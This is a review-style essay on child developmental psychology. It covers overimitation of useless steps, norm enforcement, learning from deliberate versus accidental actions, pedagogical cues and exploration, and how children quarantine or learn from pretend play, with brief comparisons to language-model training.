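Children also copy more when they have reason to doubt their own understanding. In *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* (2021), Frick, Schleihauf and colleagues gave 131 children aged nine and ten a minute to get a sticker out of a bottle, then showed them how to make a hook for it. Those who had failed were more likely to copy a useless step from the demonstration. This fits the idea that copying depends on evidence about what works, which Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues explore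 in *Children’s Imitation of Causal Action Sequences*.

Frick and colleagues also found that children copied more when the adult used one tool for both steps than when the adult used two. They suggest that when a tool is useful in one step, the other step looks useful too. But the useless step also differed between these conditions. The adult made a loop in a pipe-cleaner in the one-tool condition and laid a string around the bottle in the two-tool condition. Children may simply have found the loop more worth copying.

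### The proper way to do it

A child may know that a step has no effect and still think it belongs to the activity. In *Why do children overimitate*, Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) compare this with football, where players could get the ball across the line more easily with their hands, but then they would not be playing football.

In 2011, Kenward and colleagues asked five-year-olds, before their turn, whether they would perform a useless step and why. Only 10% gave a causal reason, and the other 90% could not justify the step, according to *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, 2014). This is evidence against the children having a causal belief they could put into words, but being unable to explain the step does not show that they were following a rule.

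A child's reaction when someone else leaves the step out is more informative. Kenward's next paper, *Over-imitating preschoolers believe unnecessary actions are normative* (2012), reported that children enforced the useless step on a third party. A child who merely wants to be like the adult has little reason to do that, but one who believes the step is causally necessary may be warning the other player that the object won't work.

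Keupp and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish a warning from a complaint about a broken rule. They tested 95 children, aged three or five, on three games. In one, an adult turned a clock hand on a separate box, then lifted barriers so that a marble rolled down a slope and rang a bell. After the child's turn, a puppet played twice, once without the useless step. The bell rang both times. A child who had believed the clock hand was needed to ring the bell could now see that she was wrong, and would no longer have a reason to complain.

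Children protested in 29% of the trials in which the puppet left out the useless step, and hardly ever when the puppet included it. About half of the children protested at least once. In most of these protests, children used explicitly normative language, such as telling the puppet that it "must" do the task a certain way. Some children protested even after the bell had rung, which a mistaken belief about the bell cannot easily explain.

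Children's protests also depended on how the adult presented the sequence. She showed some children how the bell rang, then announced that she would do something else, called "daxing", and performed the whole sequence. She told others only that she was going to ring the bells. Children in the first group protested more. In both groups, five-year-olds judged more often than chance that leaving out the step was a mistake and that performing it was correct, but three-year-olds did not.

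These results are good evidence that many children learn a norm from the demonstration, but weaker evidence that they copy because of the norm. Every child copied a useless step at least once on their first turns, including the many who never protested, and the presentation that increased protest did not significantly increase copying. There may have been little room for an increase, because copying was already very common.

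The experiment also weakens the hidden-cause explanation, because children copied the useless steps at high rates even though the objects involved did not touch the main apparatus. By contrast, when Lyons and colleagues removed the connector, copying fell to a level that did not differ significantly from that of children who had seen no demonstration. The hidden-cause explanation may therefore hold for some tasks but not for others in which the adult presents the sequence as a game.

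### Pleasing the demonstrator

A third possibility is that children copy useless steps to get on well with the person who performed them. The most direct test varies who is present while the child's knowledge of the object stays the same. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (Schleihauf and Hoehl, 2021) cites an experiment by Nielsen and Blank in which children saw both an inefficient and an efficient solution. The children kept copying the useless steps if the adult who had performed them stayed in the room. Neither solution works better when a particular adult is watching, so a causal belief does not explain this. A norm could explain it if children thought that each adult had her own rules.

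Marsh and colleagues made the causal explanation less likely by using very simple objects. They showed 94 children aged five to eight how to open boxes, build a tower of blocks and fold a paper fan, with a useless step in each sequence, such as tapping a lid twice. The experimenter asked the children to reach the goal as quickly as possible. Afterwards, the children rated the steps on a scale from sensible to silly. They had often copied steps they rated as silly.

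Older children copied more from an adult in the room than from one on video, which fits a social motive. But they copied less after the adult had made eye contact, whereas natural pedagogy would predict more copying.

People also copy strangers who have no interest in them, so a wish to please cannot be the whole explanation. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) placed a transparent puzzle box among the games for visitors at Edinburgh Zoo. When someone came near, a researcher posing as another visitor opened the box, including the same kind of useless steps that Horner and Whiten had used. She laughed at the note inside, put it back and wandered off. Of the 100 people who had seen her, 84 performed at least some of the useless steps, compared with 18 of the 121 who had not.

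Adults copied her about as often as children did. Assignment to groups was not fully random, because visitors who reached the box before the researcher could begin went into the control group. The researchers also excluded anyone who failed to retrieve the note. Neither problem is likely to explain a difference between 84% and 15%. Nobody had asked these visitors to copy or told them how the game should go, and they did not know anybody was watching.

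Adults in a laboratory copied more selectively. *Investigating the Mechanisms of Cultural Acquisition* found that they copied useless steps even when saving time could earn them money, but fewer than half did so when they thought the demonstrator was a fellow participant. Perhaps they assumed that another participant knew no more than they did, whereas the zoo visitors thought the stranger had worked out the game.

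*I wanna be like you* (2025) tested 73 infants aged 16 to 21 months and found no link between how many useless steps they copied and how much they preferred a human to a robot. That preference is only a rough measure of the wish to affiliate with someone, so the result is weak evidence against a social motive for copying.

### Copying someone who has behaved badly

If children copy to be like the demonstrator, they should copy less from someone they have reason to dislike. They do notice bad behaviour. In experiments cited by Schleihauf and Hoehl, three-year-olds avoided helping an adult who had harmed someone, and 16-month-olds disregarded an antisocial character's preferences when choosing food.

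To find out whether this extends to useless steps, Schleihauf and Hoehl had children, aged about five and a half, colour pictures with three adults. One adult proudly showed her picture to the others. A second tore it up and threw it away, and a third comforted the victim and gave her a new one. Either the helper or the adult who had torn the picture then showed the child how to get a marble out of a clear box with a magnetic rod. She clapped, pushed a lever, tapped the rod on her palm and pressed a button before using the rod, although only the rod was needed. Both adults left the room while the child had a turn. Then the adult who had not demonstrated took out a marble with the rod alone, and the child had another turn in private.

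The table shows how many of the four useless steps children performed on average. A separate group of 28 children had one turn without a demonstration.

| Who demonstrated the useless steps | After the useless steps | After the efficient solution |
|---|---|---|
| The helper (28 children) | 2.14 | 1.21 |
| The adult who tore the picture (33 children) | 1.61 | 0.97 |
| Nobody (28 children) | 0.6 | – |

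On the first turn, children who had watched either adult performed the useless steps far more often than children who had seen no demonstration, and copying did not differ significantly between the two adults. Children in both groups copied less after they had seen the efficient solution. Schleihauf and Hoehl conclude that children prefer the helper at this stage, because only those who had learned the useless steps from her still performed them significantly more often than the no-demonstration group.

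That conclusion is hard to accept. The two groups did not differ significantly on the second turn (p = .63). Schleihauf and Hoehl acknowledge that the drop in copying did not differ significantly either (p = .51). The averages moved closer together. The lever also distorts the comparison with the 28 children who saw no demonstration, because half of them pushed it anyway. Only 3 of them pressed the button. After seeing the efficient solution, 15 of the 28 children who had learned to press the button from the helper still pressed it, as did 14 of the 33 who had learned to press it from the adult who tore the picture. Many children therefore kept copying her even when they knew they didn't need to.

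Schleihauf and Hoehl explain the overall fall in copying with a two-process account. Children first copy actions on the box quickly and without much thought. Seeing a second solution makes them consider whether the extra steps are worth doing, and social motives can then influence their decision. But knowing an efficient solution does not always reduce copying. Preschoolers in Speidel (2020) first saw and copied an efficient two-step solution, then also copied a four-step demonstration with useless steps. Children in both experiments may partly have been copying whichever demonstration they saw last.

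Other experiments have also found that a demonstrator's morals have little effect on whether children copy useless steps. Schleihauf and Hoehl describe one in which children aged four to eight in two Australian communities copied such steps about equally from prosocial and antisocial adults. In another, children of the same ages mostly copied members of their own group, whether or not those members had behaved well.

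On this evidence, children mainly copy the act. They copy it from strangers and wrongdoers, and often when they are alone. Many also learn a norm and apply it to other people, but more children copy the act than protest when someone breaks the norm. The demonstrator matters in some ways, such as whether she stays in the room, but her moral character has little measurable effect.

This may be sensible, because tearing up a drawing shows that an adult is unkind, but not that she is wrong about how to get marbles out of a box. Evidence of what a demonstrator knows does seem to matter, at least to older children. In *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping ‘over-imitation’*, six- and seven-year-olds copied more of an inefficient method when they knew someone had taught it to the demonstrator. Schleihauf and Hoehl measured only what children did with the box, so their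 experiment does not show whether copying an unkind adult's useless steps makes a child more likely to copy her unkindness.

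## Accidents, deliberate acts and lessons

A child who copies a useless tap on a box is copying something the adult meant to do. To test whether the intention matters, psychologists have kept an action's outcome the same and changed only whether the adult seemed to intend it.

In *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions* (Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello, 1998), an adult showed 20 infants two-step actions that made objects do something interesting. The adult said "There!" with some actions, as if they were deliberate, and "Woops!" with others, as if they were accidental. When the infants tried to produce the results themselves, they copied almost twice as many deliberate actions as accidental ones. They may have understood which actions the adult intended, or they may have avoided the actions that went with "Woops!" because it sounds discouraging,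 which they could do without knowing what an accident is.

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, avoided this problem by having an adult fail without comment. He tested 40 children aged 18 months in four groups of 10. For one group, the adult tried to pull apart a dumbbell-shaped toy, but his hand slipped off the end. He also tried to press a button with a stick but hit the box beside it instead. He failed three times with each of five objects and never looked or sounded disappointed. A second group saw him succeed, and in two control groups he neither performed the actions nor tried to.

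Children who had seen only an adult's failed attempts with a toy completed the action he had been attempting. If they had been copying his movements, they would have let their own hands slip off the toy. But a failed attempt also shows which parts of an object go together, so a child might work out the rest without thinking about the adult's goal. To test this, Meltzoff built a mechanical device that traced the same movements as the adult's hand. Children who watched the device did not complete the action, though a machine handling a toy may simply have puzzled them.

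### Blocks that should have been magnetic

These experiments test which action a child reproduces. Butler and Markman (2010), in *Pedagogical Cues Influence Children's Inductive Inference and Exploratory Play*, instead studied what children conclude about the object, testing 32 three-year-olds and 32 four-year-olds. An experimenter taught each child that a small wooden block was called a "blicket". The block had magnetic tape hidden at one end. He and the child then made paper houses, which gave him an excuse to put paperclips on the table and separated the naming lesson from what followed.

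While tidying up, the experimenter said "Look, watch this!" to half of the children and picked up some paperclips with the block. With the others, he pretended to drop the block on the paperclips and said "Oops!" He then put out ten more blickets, which looked identical but were not magnetic. He told the child to play and sat facing away for a minute.

After the deliberate demonstration, four-year-olds spent an average of 47 seconds trying to pick up paperclips with the new blocks and made 9.3 attempts. After the accident, they spent 25 seconds and made 2.9 attempts. Among the three-year-olds, 8 of 16 tried the new blocks after the deliberate demonstration and none of 16 did after the accident.

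In the lamp study, the infant receives the same lamp that the adult used, and researchers record whether she copies the adult's method. In the blicket experiments, the child receives new objects, and every attempt fails. Her first attempt may be simple copying, but if she keeps trying after several failures, she probably expected the new blickets to work. The number of failures before she stops is therefore a rough measure of how strongly she has generalized from the first blicket to the rest. Because they measure generalization, these experiments are closer than the lamp study to the research on fine-tuned models. *The Efficiency of Infants' Exploratory Play Is Related to Longer-Term Cognitive Development* describes a similar task in which the experimenter shakes a rattle, then gives the child a silent toy of the same shape in another colour and counts how many times the child shakes it.

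The measure is imperfect, because a child may also persist if she enjoys the activity or thinks the adult wants her to play with the paperclips. But the difference between the groups still needs explaining, because the accident was just as good evidence that the first block was magnetic. Children may draw on what the adult seems to know. An adult who uses a blicket as a magnet on purpose probably knows what blickets do, whereas one who discovers the magnetism by dropping the block may have found an unusual blicket.

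"Oops!" might also have made the magnetism seem undesirable, or the deliberate action might have picked up more paperclips. To test these simpler explanations, Butler and Markman ran the experiment again with 64 new children. The experimenter said "Wow!" in both conditions, and picked up two paperclips on purpose or an average of 2.4 by accident. Four-year-olds averaged 7.6 attempts after the deliberate demonstration and 2.8 after the accident. Of the three-year-olds, 12 of 16 tried the new blocks after the deliberate demonstration, compared with 5 of 16 after the accident. These results make the simpler explanations less likely, but the experimenter still said "Oops!" in the accidental condition and "Look, watch this!" in the deliberate one.

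### Using an object and teaching about it

Butler and Markman acknowledged that the deliberate demonstration was also a lesson. To separate the two, an adult has to use the object on purpose while ignoring the child. In *Preschoolers' use of communicative cues to guide inductive inference*, Butler (2012) compared accidents, deliberate use and lessons in six experiments with 312 preschoolers, and found that the differences strongly affected what the children inferred.

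Butler and Tomasello (2016), in *Two- and 3-year-olds integrate linguistic and pedagogical cues in guiding inductive generalization*, made the same comparison with 192 younger children in Germany. In the lesson, an adult said "Look!" and picked up paperclips with a magnetic tube. In the deliberate condition, she did the same without speaking to the child or making eye contact. In the accidental condition, she appeared to drop the tube and said "Oops!" In all three conditions, she then said "Cool!" and gave the child the tube, followed by three that looked identical but were not magnetic. With half of the children, she called the tubes "doffels", once in passing before the demonstration and again when she brought out the new ones.

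The table shows the average number of times children tried to pick up paperclips with the new tubes in 90 seconds. Each average comes from 16 children.

| Age and name | Lesson | Deliberate use | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, "doffel" | 8.5 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Two, no name | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Three, "doffel" | 9.1 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Three, no name | 8.4 | 7.3 | 3.4 |

When the tubes had a name, children of both ages persisted much longer after a lesson than after deliberate use. Without a name, the difference was small and not statistically significant. In every group, children made more attempts on average after deliberate use than after an accident, but this difference was statistically significant only among two-year-olds who had heard the name.

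Butler and Tomasello think the name affected the two age groups differently. Two-year-olds may have needed it to see that the tubes belonged together. Three-year-olds generalized readily without it, and hearing it seemed to make them more cautious after deliberate use. Knowing that doffels were a named kind of object, they may have reasoned that the adult would have pointed out the magnetism if it mattered. The table alone is weak evidence for this caution. Average attempts fell from 7.3 to 4.1, but the published averages and spreads give a p-value of about .13 for that drop.

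A follow-up with 64 more children supports it better. The adult said "doffel" only once, while complaining about the mess on the table, and never used the word for the new tubes. Three-year-olds then made 8.8 attempts after a lesson and 1.8 after deliberate use. Two-year-olds made 4.1 after a lesson and 2.6 after deliberate use, a difference that was not significant. This is what one would expect if two-year-olds needed to hear the name applied to the tubes.

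Deliberate use may still be enough sometimes. Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) point out in *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences* that children sometimes treat almost any confident action on a new object as the right way to use it. On this view, a lesson makes children rely more heavily on a conclusion they might have reached anyway. That would fit the three-year-olds who heard no name, since they persisted almost as long after deliberate use as after a lesson.

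### Sorting the spoodles

A child who persists expects similar objects to share a property, but she may not think the property is what makes them the same kind of thing. Butler and Markman tested whether children think this by asking them to sort objects, in an experiment described in RealClearEducation's *Kids Don't Learn Better Just Because They're Young 'Little Sponges'* (2014). Children aged four and five learned that an object was called a "spoodle". They then saw an adult pick up paperclips with it, either as a lesson, for her own purposes or by accident. The adult said "wow!" in all three conditions.

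The children next had to decide which of 16 objects were spoodles. Half looked identical to the original and half were another colour, and half of each colour were magnetic. The informative objects matched the original in only one respect. A child who goes by function rather than appearance will accept a magnetic object in the wrong colour and reject a non-magnetic one in the right colour.

Children who had seen the adult use the spoodle for her own purposes classified objects by colour, even though they could have inferred from her action that the magnetism was useful. Children she had taught gave weight to magnetism instead, so the lesson changed how they classified objects she had never touched. Younger children may be able to do something similar with familiar objects. Kovacs and colleagues (2016) found that non-verbal communication could lead one-year-olds to disregard an object's surface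 features when working out what kind of thing it was.

### Attention and surprise

An adult who says "Look!" may simply make the child watch more closely and remember the magnetism better. Butler and Tomasello checked where children were looking during the demonstration and excluded the two who looked at neither the adult nor the object. The rest saw what happened, but they may not all have paid equal attention.

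The effect of the name is more informative, because if "Look!" worked only by attracting attention, it should have increased persistence whether or not the tubes had a name. Among two-year-olds, the advantage of a lesson over deliberate use was significantly larger with a name than without one (p ≈ .03, calculated from the published figures). The same comparison was not significant among three-year-olds (p ≈ .16), so for them the argument depends more on the follow-up.

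Research that Butler and Markman published in 2014 provides better evidence. Butler and Tomasello report that when an adult taught children about a sticker on the bottom of an object, the children did not treat the sticker as a defining feature. A lesson draws attention to a sticker as well as to a magnet, so attention alone should have made both seem important. The children seem to have combined the adult's apparent wish to teach them with what they already knew about which properties matter. Butler also found that during a longer interaction, preschoolers could tell which of an adult's actions were meant for them, so they do not take everything a friendly adult does as a lesson.

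Surprise is harder to separate from generalization, because a child will be surprised by a blicket that fails only if she expected it to work. If the lesson makes her more surprised when the new blocks fail, that is a sign that she has generalized. Surprise at the original demonstration probably doesn't explain why children persisted more after the lesson. An accident that makes paperclips jump onto a block is, if anything, more surprising than an adult showing what the block can do, and children persisted less after the accident.

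### The cost of a complete lesson

Three-year-olds may also draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out of a lesson, if they treat an adult's silence about magnetism as a sign that it is unimportant. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues tested this with 85 children aged four to six in a science museum. They built a toy from coloured pipes and gave it four hidden functions. One tube squeaked when pulled, another lit up, a pad played music and a pair of tubes held a mirror.

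The experimenter told some children she would show them how her toy worked, then made it squeak. In an interrupted lesson, she did the same but broke off immediately afterwards, saying she had forgotten to write something down. In the accidental condition, she said she had just found the toy, made it squeak as if by mistake, and then did it again. A fourth group saw no demonstration. She encouraged all the children to figure out how the toy worked and left them to play.

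| | Lesson | Interrupted lesson | Accident | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent playing (seconds) | 119 | 180 | 133 | 206 |
| Kinds of action tried | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Share of time on the squeaker | 68% | 53% | 38% | – |
| Other functions found (out of 3) | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Bonawitz and colleagues argue that the children were being reasonable. A helpful teacher who knows a toy well will show everything it does, so if she shows only the squeaker, there is probably nothing else to find. That conclusion doesn't follow if she has to leave early or has only just found the toy. In the experiment the conclusion was wrong, and the children who received the full lesson missed functions that others found.

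The interrupted lesson is a useful control for attention, because the experimenter also addressed those children and showed them the same squeak. But the main tests compared the full lesson with the other three conditions combined, so they don't establish that it differed from each one. For example, children played for only about 14 seconds longer after the accident than after the full lesson. In the full lesson, the experimenter also said, "This is how my toy works!", which comes close to telling children that there is nothing more to discover.

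A second experiment makes it harder to explain the result by attention. Children explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after overhearing her teach another adult. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that another child probably knows as little as the child listening, so a lesson suited to one should also suit the other. An adult may already know about the other functions or not care about them. This result also suggests that a child can learn from a lesson in this way without an adult looking at her or calling her name.

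Butler and Markman note that a lesson made the children in their study more curious. This need not contradict these results, because the two experiments measured different kinds of exploration. Children explored the blickets by trying the same action on new objects, and the pipe toy by trying new actions on it. A child who concludes from a lesson that magnetism is what matters about blickets has reason to look for it in other blickets, and less reason to look for other properties in the first one.

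### When children make the discovery themselves

*The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* leaves open whether exploration narrows because an adult is teaching or because she has chosen what to show. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, separated these possibilities with 148 Hungarian children of the same ages and a new toy that also had four functions. One group saw a full lesson and another saw an interrupted one. In two other groups, each child played until she found a function by herself, and the adult then took the toy away. The adult said "Super! This is how this toy can be played with!" to children in one of these groups and only "Super" to those in the other. A fifth group played without intervention.

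Children again explored more narrowly after the full lesson, though the effect was less clear than in the original study. They tried an average of 4.4 kinds of action, compared with 6.2 after the interrupted lesson, and found an average of 0.7 of the other functions, compared with 1.3. When Zsoldos and Király compared the full lesson with the other three experimental conditions, the difference in kinds of action was significant (p = .006), but the difference in functions found (p = .044) missed the stricter threshold they had set because they were running two tests. Playing time did not differ between the groups, so this part of the original result did not replicate. Zsoldos and Király also cite a direct replication by Shneidman and colleagues among the studies in which teaching reduced exploration.

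Children who had made their own discovery and then heard an adult say how the toy "can be played with" tried 5.8 kinds of action and found 1.1 other functions. Neither figure differed significantly from that for children who had simply played. But they spent 53% of their time on the function the adult had commented on, about the same as children who had been given the full lesson (52%), so they had evidently taken the comment seriously.

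Zsoldos and Király conclude that teaching and exploration can work together, and that teaching narrows exploration only when the adult also demonstrates. This is compatible with the reasoning Bonawitz and colleagues propose. An adult who comments on something the child found did not choose it from everything the toy can do, so the child has less reason to think the toy does nothing else.

The difference between demonstration and discovery is less certain than that conclusion suggests. Zsoldos and Király replaced 10 children in the discovery groups who would not explore the toy or could not find a function, but only 5 passive children in the demonstration groups. The discovery groups may therefore have started with keener explorers. In another analysis that combined the groups, children tried fewer kinds of action after teaching, whether or not the adult had demonstrated anything (5.1 compared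 with 6.1, p = .021).

Teaching by comment may also be common outside the laboratory. Zsoldos and Király cite anthropologists who report that adults in rural societies help children learn to hunt by choosing their toys and giving feedback on what the children do.

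## Pretend play and stories

A mother holds a banana to her ear, says "Hello, Grandma!" and passes it to her son, who is nearly two. He says hello to Grandma and then eats the banana. He doesn't seem to conclude that people make calls with bananas, even though his mother acted on purpose, did it for him and seemed to know what she was doing. When an adult picks up paperclips with an unfamiliar block in the same manner, preschoolers do generalize, and expect similar blocks to be magnetic.

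Infants learn what telephones are partly by watching people talk into them. Leslie (1987), in *Pretense and Representation*, points out that if an infant learned in the same way from watching his mother pretend a banana was a telephone, he would end up with "some funny ideas about either bananas or mother or both". Leslie concluded that the mind must quarantine pretence, keeping what is true only in the game apart from what it believes about the world. The term "quarantine" can also cover conduct, because a child may know that a story is made up and still behave like its hero. The same question arises about language models trained on role-play, which may carry a character's beliefs or behaviour outside the role.

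### Leslie's quotation marks

Leslie starts from primary representations, which are thoughts that describe the world literally, such as *this is a banana*. If a child pretended that a banana was a telephone by linking two of these representations, her idea of a telephone would also refer to the banana. If that link had the same standing as the one to real telephones, her idea of a telephone would change to include bananas. She could then no longer pretend that a banana is a telephone, because she would take it to be one. Leslie calls this representational abuse.

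The problem affects all three basic forms of pretence he describes. A child may let one object stand for another, give an object a property it lacks, or imagine an object that is not there. If she pretends that an empty cup contains tea, for example, and stores the thought as literally true, she can no longer infer that an empty cup has nothing in it.

In Leslie's solution, which he calls decoupling, the mind copies the primary representation and puts the copy in something like quotation marks. Someone who reports that John said "The king of France is bald" has not claimed that France has a king. In the same way, the quoted copy is not a claim about the world, so the child can change it to "this banana is a telephone". She then attaches it to a person and an attitude, as in *Mother pretends "this banana is a telephone"*. The original thought, *this is a banana*, stays outside the quotation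 marks and still guides what the child does with the fruit.

The child can still use her knowledge of the real world, such as that turning over a full cup spills its contents and wets the table. If she turns over a cup of pretend tea, she can conclude that the table is "wet". By Leslie's rule, a conclusion drawn from a quoted thought stays inside the quotation marks, so she may mop the table without expecting it to feel damp.

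Decoupling also distinguishes pretending from making a mistake. A child who mistakes a shell for a cup represents it only as a cup, while a child who pretends it is a cup also represents it, correctly, as a shell. Leslie argues that the same mechanism lets children pretend and understand other people's pretending, since the two differ only in who is pretending. On this view, the pretence that emerges between 18 and 24 months is an early sign that children understand mental states.

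### Pretending as acting as if

Other researchers doubt that such young children think about mental states when they watch someone pretend. Nichols and Stich, among others, propose in *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense* that a young child understands pretending as acting in a way that would be appropriate if the pretence were true. If so, the boy would only need to notice that his mother is treating the banana the way people treat telephones.

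Angeline Lillard's experiments with a troll called Moe, described in *Understanding pretense as causal inference* (Sobel, 2023), support this view. Lillard told four-year-olds that Moe was hopping like a kangaroo but came from a land without kangaroos and knew nothing about them. The children generally said he was pretending to be a kangaroo, although they could pass standard false-belief tests. In related studies, preschoolers said only 35% of the time that a person needs a brain to pretend, and children said that a spinning top that looked like a ballerina was pretending to be one.

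These answers may partly reflect how children understand strange stories and the word "pretend". *Young Children Know That Trying Is Not Pretending* (Rakoczy, Tomasello and Striano, 2004) points to a version in which Moe hopped like a rabbit without wanting to. Most four-year-olds still said he was pretending. Children did better when researchers added that he was walking on hot pavement and did not want to burn his feet. This looks like explaining away, since the hot pavement accounts for the hopping and leaves less reason to think Moe is pretending.

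Experiments with infants do not settle the dispute either. Sobel describes one in which 15-month-olds watched an adult pretend to pour water into one of two cups. The infants looked longer when she then pretended to drink from the other cup. But in a later experiment, infants also noticed such mismatches when the actions were real, so they may simply have expected one action to follow another.

Sobel proposes that children judge whether someone is pretending by reasoning about causes. Moe could be hopping because he wants to imitate a kangaroo or because of something else, and a child must learn how to use what Moe knows and intends to tell which. So a four-year-old may reason well about causes in general but not yet know that people can only pretend to be animals they have heard of.

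Both Leslie and his critics can explain why the boy learns nothing false about bananas. On Leslie's account, the quotation marks keep the pretense separate from the boy's beliefs about real bananas. On the rival account, he represents his mother as acting as she would *if* the banana were a telephone, which doesn't require him to believe that it is one. The accounts differ more clearly when someone acts as if something were true without pretending.

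### Trying to write and pretending to write

An adult who moves a pen across paper without leaving a mark may be pretending to write or trying to write with a pen that doesn't work. In both cases, he behaves as he would if the pen were writing. If children had only a general idea of acting as if something were true, they should treat the two cases alike.

Rakoczy and colleagues tested this with 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds. An experimenter showed each child four acts of pretending and four of trying, involving writing, pouring, drinking and eating. When he was trying, he looked at the object with surprise and frustration and said "Hmm?" When he was pretending, he looked playful and made suitable noises. The child then had a turn with the object. A child who looked closely could make most of the objects work. The pen, for example, had a pencil lead under its cap.

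Three-year-olds mostly performed the real action, or tried to, after seeing the experimenter try, and mostly pretended after seeing him pretend. Two-year-olds also made real attempts after seeing him try, but after seeing him pretend they were as likely to try as to pretend. They still pretended more often than after seeing him try, so they had noticed some difference. They may have found a working pen too tempting to only pretend with. In pilot tests, even three-year-olds hardly ever pretended when the experimenter used an ordinary pen.

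Children might produce these results by copying the adult's manner, frowning when he frowned and playing when he played. Announcing the action beforehand, as in "I am going to eat something now", did not change the pattern in a second group of 24 three-year-olds, but they could have ignored the announcement. The researchers therefore gave 18 more three-year-olds a teddy bear, a bowl with a fork, and a toy wrench that could open containers. Children might pretend to drink or give the bear a drink after the adult pretended to pour, and they might open the container with the wrench after he tried and failed to pour. He had not demonstrated any of these actions, although the children had practised similar ones during the warm-up.

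This last experiment provides strong evidence for trying but weak evidence for pretending. Children gave more of the matching responses in both cases, but the reported p-value for pretending, below .04, comes from a one-sided test, and the two-sided value is about .08. The three experiments together make it likely that three-year-olds recognize when an adult intends only to act as if something were true. They do not show that children understand what the adult believes, and Rakoczy and colleagues place their own view between Leslie's and his critics'.

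These results also show how much the adult's manner helps children recognise pretence. Children cannot identify pretence from a missing result alone, because a failed attempt also leaves no marks on the paper. According to *What makes an act a pretense one*, from Lillard's laboratory, adults seldom tell young children that they are pretending. Children therefore have to rely on what is absent, such as the tea or the ink, and on changes in how the adult acts. Leslie writes that knowing looks, smiles and exaggerated gestures often accompany pretence.

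Toddlers react differently to adults' real and pretend actions, so they pick up some of these signs. But none of them is unique to pretence. Leslie notes that a child who pushes a toy car while making engine noises may not be pretending, because she may think this is simply what people do with toy cars.

### Learning facts from a game

Much of what happens in pretend play is true, so children who quarantined all of it would miss useful information. People who pretend to be cats usually miaow, and a child who had never met a cat could learn something about cats from them. Hopkins, Dore and Lillard (2015), in *Do children learn from pretense?*, describe a continuum from strict quarantine to complete permeability, in which everything in the game passes into a child's beliefs. Neither extreme is plausible, because children must use what they know about real telephones to pretend that a banana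 is one, and they do not leave the game believing that bananas are telephones. It is still uncertain which information children carry back from the game to the real world.

In 2012, Shelbie Sutherland and Ori Friedman showed three- and four-year-olds a puppet of an invented animal called a nerp. The nerp ate an orange bead, which stood for a carrot, and disliked it. The researchers then had the children choose between a carrot and a cob of corn, asking some what real nerps do not like to eat and others which food nerps play with. Children asked what nerps do not like to eat chose the carrot more often, so they were not just picking the food they remembered. FORRT's *Preschoolers Acquire General Knowledge by Sharing in Pretense*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful replication with 144 children aged two to six.

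Sutherland and Friedman, in *Just Pretending Can Be Really Learning*, also found that the children had learned about nerps in particular. After the puppet play, they showed 24 children a photograph of a real animal. When the researchers called it a nerp, 88% of the children's answers about it followed the pretence. When they showed a bird and called it a "googoo bird", 54% did, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

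Another 60 children, aged four and five, watched a puppet enjoy an apple, dislike a fish, chase a horse and run from a mouse. Some heard that the puppet was a loris, a small primate that few children know, and others that it was a cat. A second experimenter then asked them open questions about real lorises or cats. Their answers matched the pretence 54% of the time for lorises and 11% for cats. Children asked what the pretend cat liked were right 71% of the time, so forgetting doesn't explain the low figure for real cats.

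This shows that children were not just playing along with the game when they answered. It is weaker evidence that they judged the pretence and rejected it, because a child who already knows what cats eat can answer from memory without considering whether she can learn anything from the puppet's taste for apples.

In a third experiment, the experimenter asked 23 children directly, after each scene, whether only pretend lorises did this or "real lorises too". Children extended the behaviour to real lorises in 69% of answers when it was plausible, such as disliking carrots, and in 32% when it was implausible (eating a hat, driving a truck, colouring with a crayon or singing). The published average and spread imply that three or four of the 11 children in the implausible condition accounted for nearly all of that 32%, while most of the others never extended the behaviour.

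### What the prop reveals

Hopkins and colleagues compared learning from pretence with learning from a plain statement. An experimenter showed 56 children of about five how a screwdriver turns a screw and bangs a drum. She then said either "Let's pretend that this screwdriver is a sprock" or that it really was a sprock as well. Either way, she used it to push a ball out of a tube and said this was what sprocks do. She gave a similar demonstration with a spoon, which she called a "coodle". In another room, after an unrelated task, a second experimenter who did not know what each child had heard produced an unfamiliar object, called it a sprock and asked which of the three jobs sprocks were for.

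Children who had pretended chose the ball and tube, or the matching job for the coodle, on 59.5% of trials, where guessing would give about a third. The other children did so on 24.2% of trials. They had heard that a screwdriver is also a sprock, so they reasonably treated "sprock" as another word for a screwdriver and chose the screw nearly half the time. The difference therefore doesn't mean that children learn better through pretence.

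The children also had to find a sprock among six objects. Those who had pretended were more likely to pick an unfamiliar object shaped like the screwdriver (26.2% of trials against 10.0%). The difference was only marginally significant, and the sprock's job, pushing a ball through a tube, might itself have suggested something long and thin. So the researchers taught 54 new children who the sprock belonged to, instead of what it did. Those who had pretended still picked the unfamiliar object of similar shape more often (40.0% against 13.2%).

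Hopkins and colleagues suggest that children think the adult chose the screwdriver because it resembles a sprock. If so, they learn from the apparent reason for her choice as well as from what she does. If an adult pretends that a banana is an old telephone, a child who has never seen such a telephone could learn that the part people hold is long and curved, without learning anything false about fruit.

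The false claims in pretence are mostly about the prop, as when a banana is a telephone or a bead is a carrot. Claims about the thing the prop stands for are often true. Children seem to quarantine the claims about the prop, discarding them when the game ends, but keep some of what they learned about telephones, nerps and sprocks.

### Realistic and fantastical stories

Picture books rarely have props to set aside, so a child must use other clues to judge which parts of a story are true. One clue is how closely the story's world resembles her own. KQED's *Children learn best from storybooks when characters are realistic* summarizes research in which preschoolers more often applied a story's solution to a new problem when the story had real people and a realistic plot than when it had fictional characters or a space adventure. Psychologists including Rebekah Richert and Patricia Ganea have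 reported such results.

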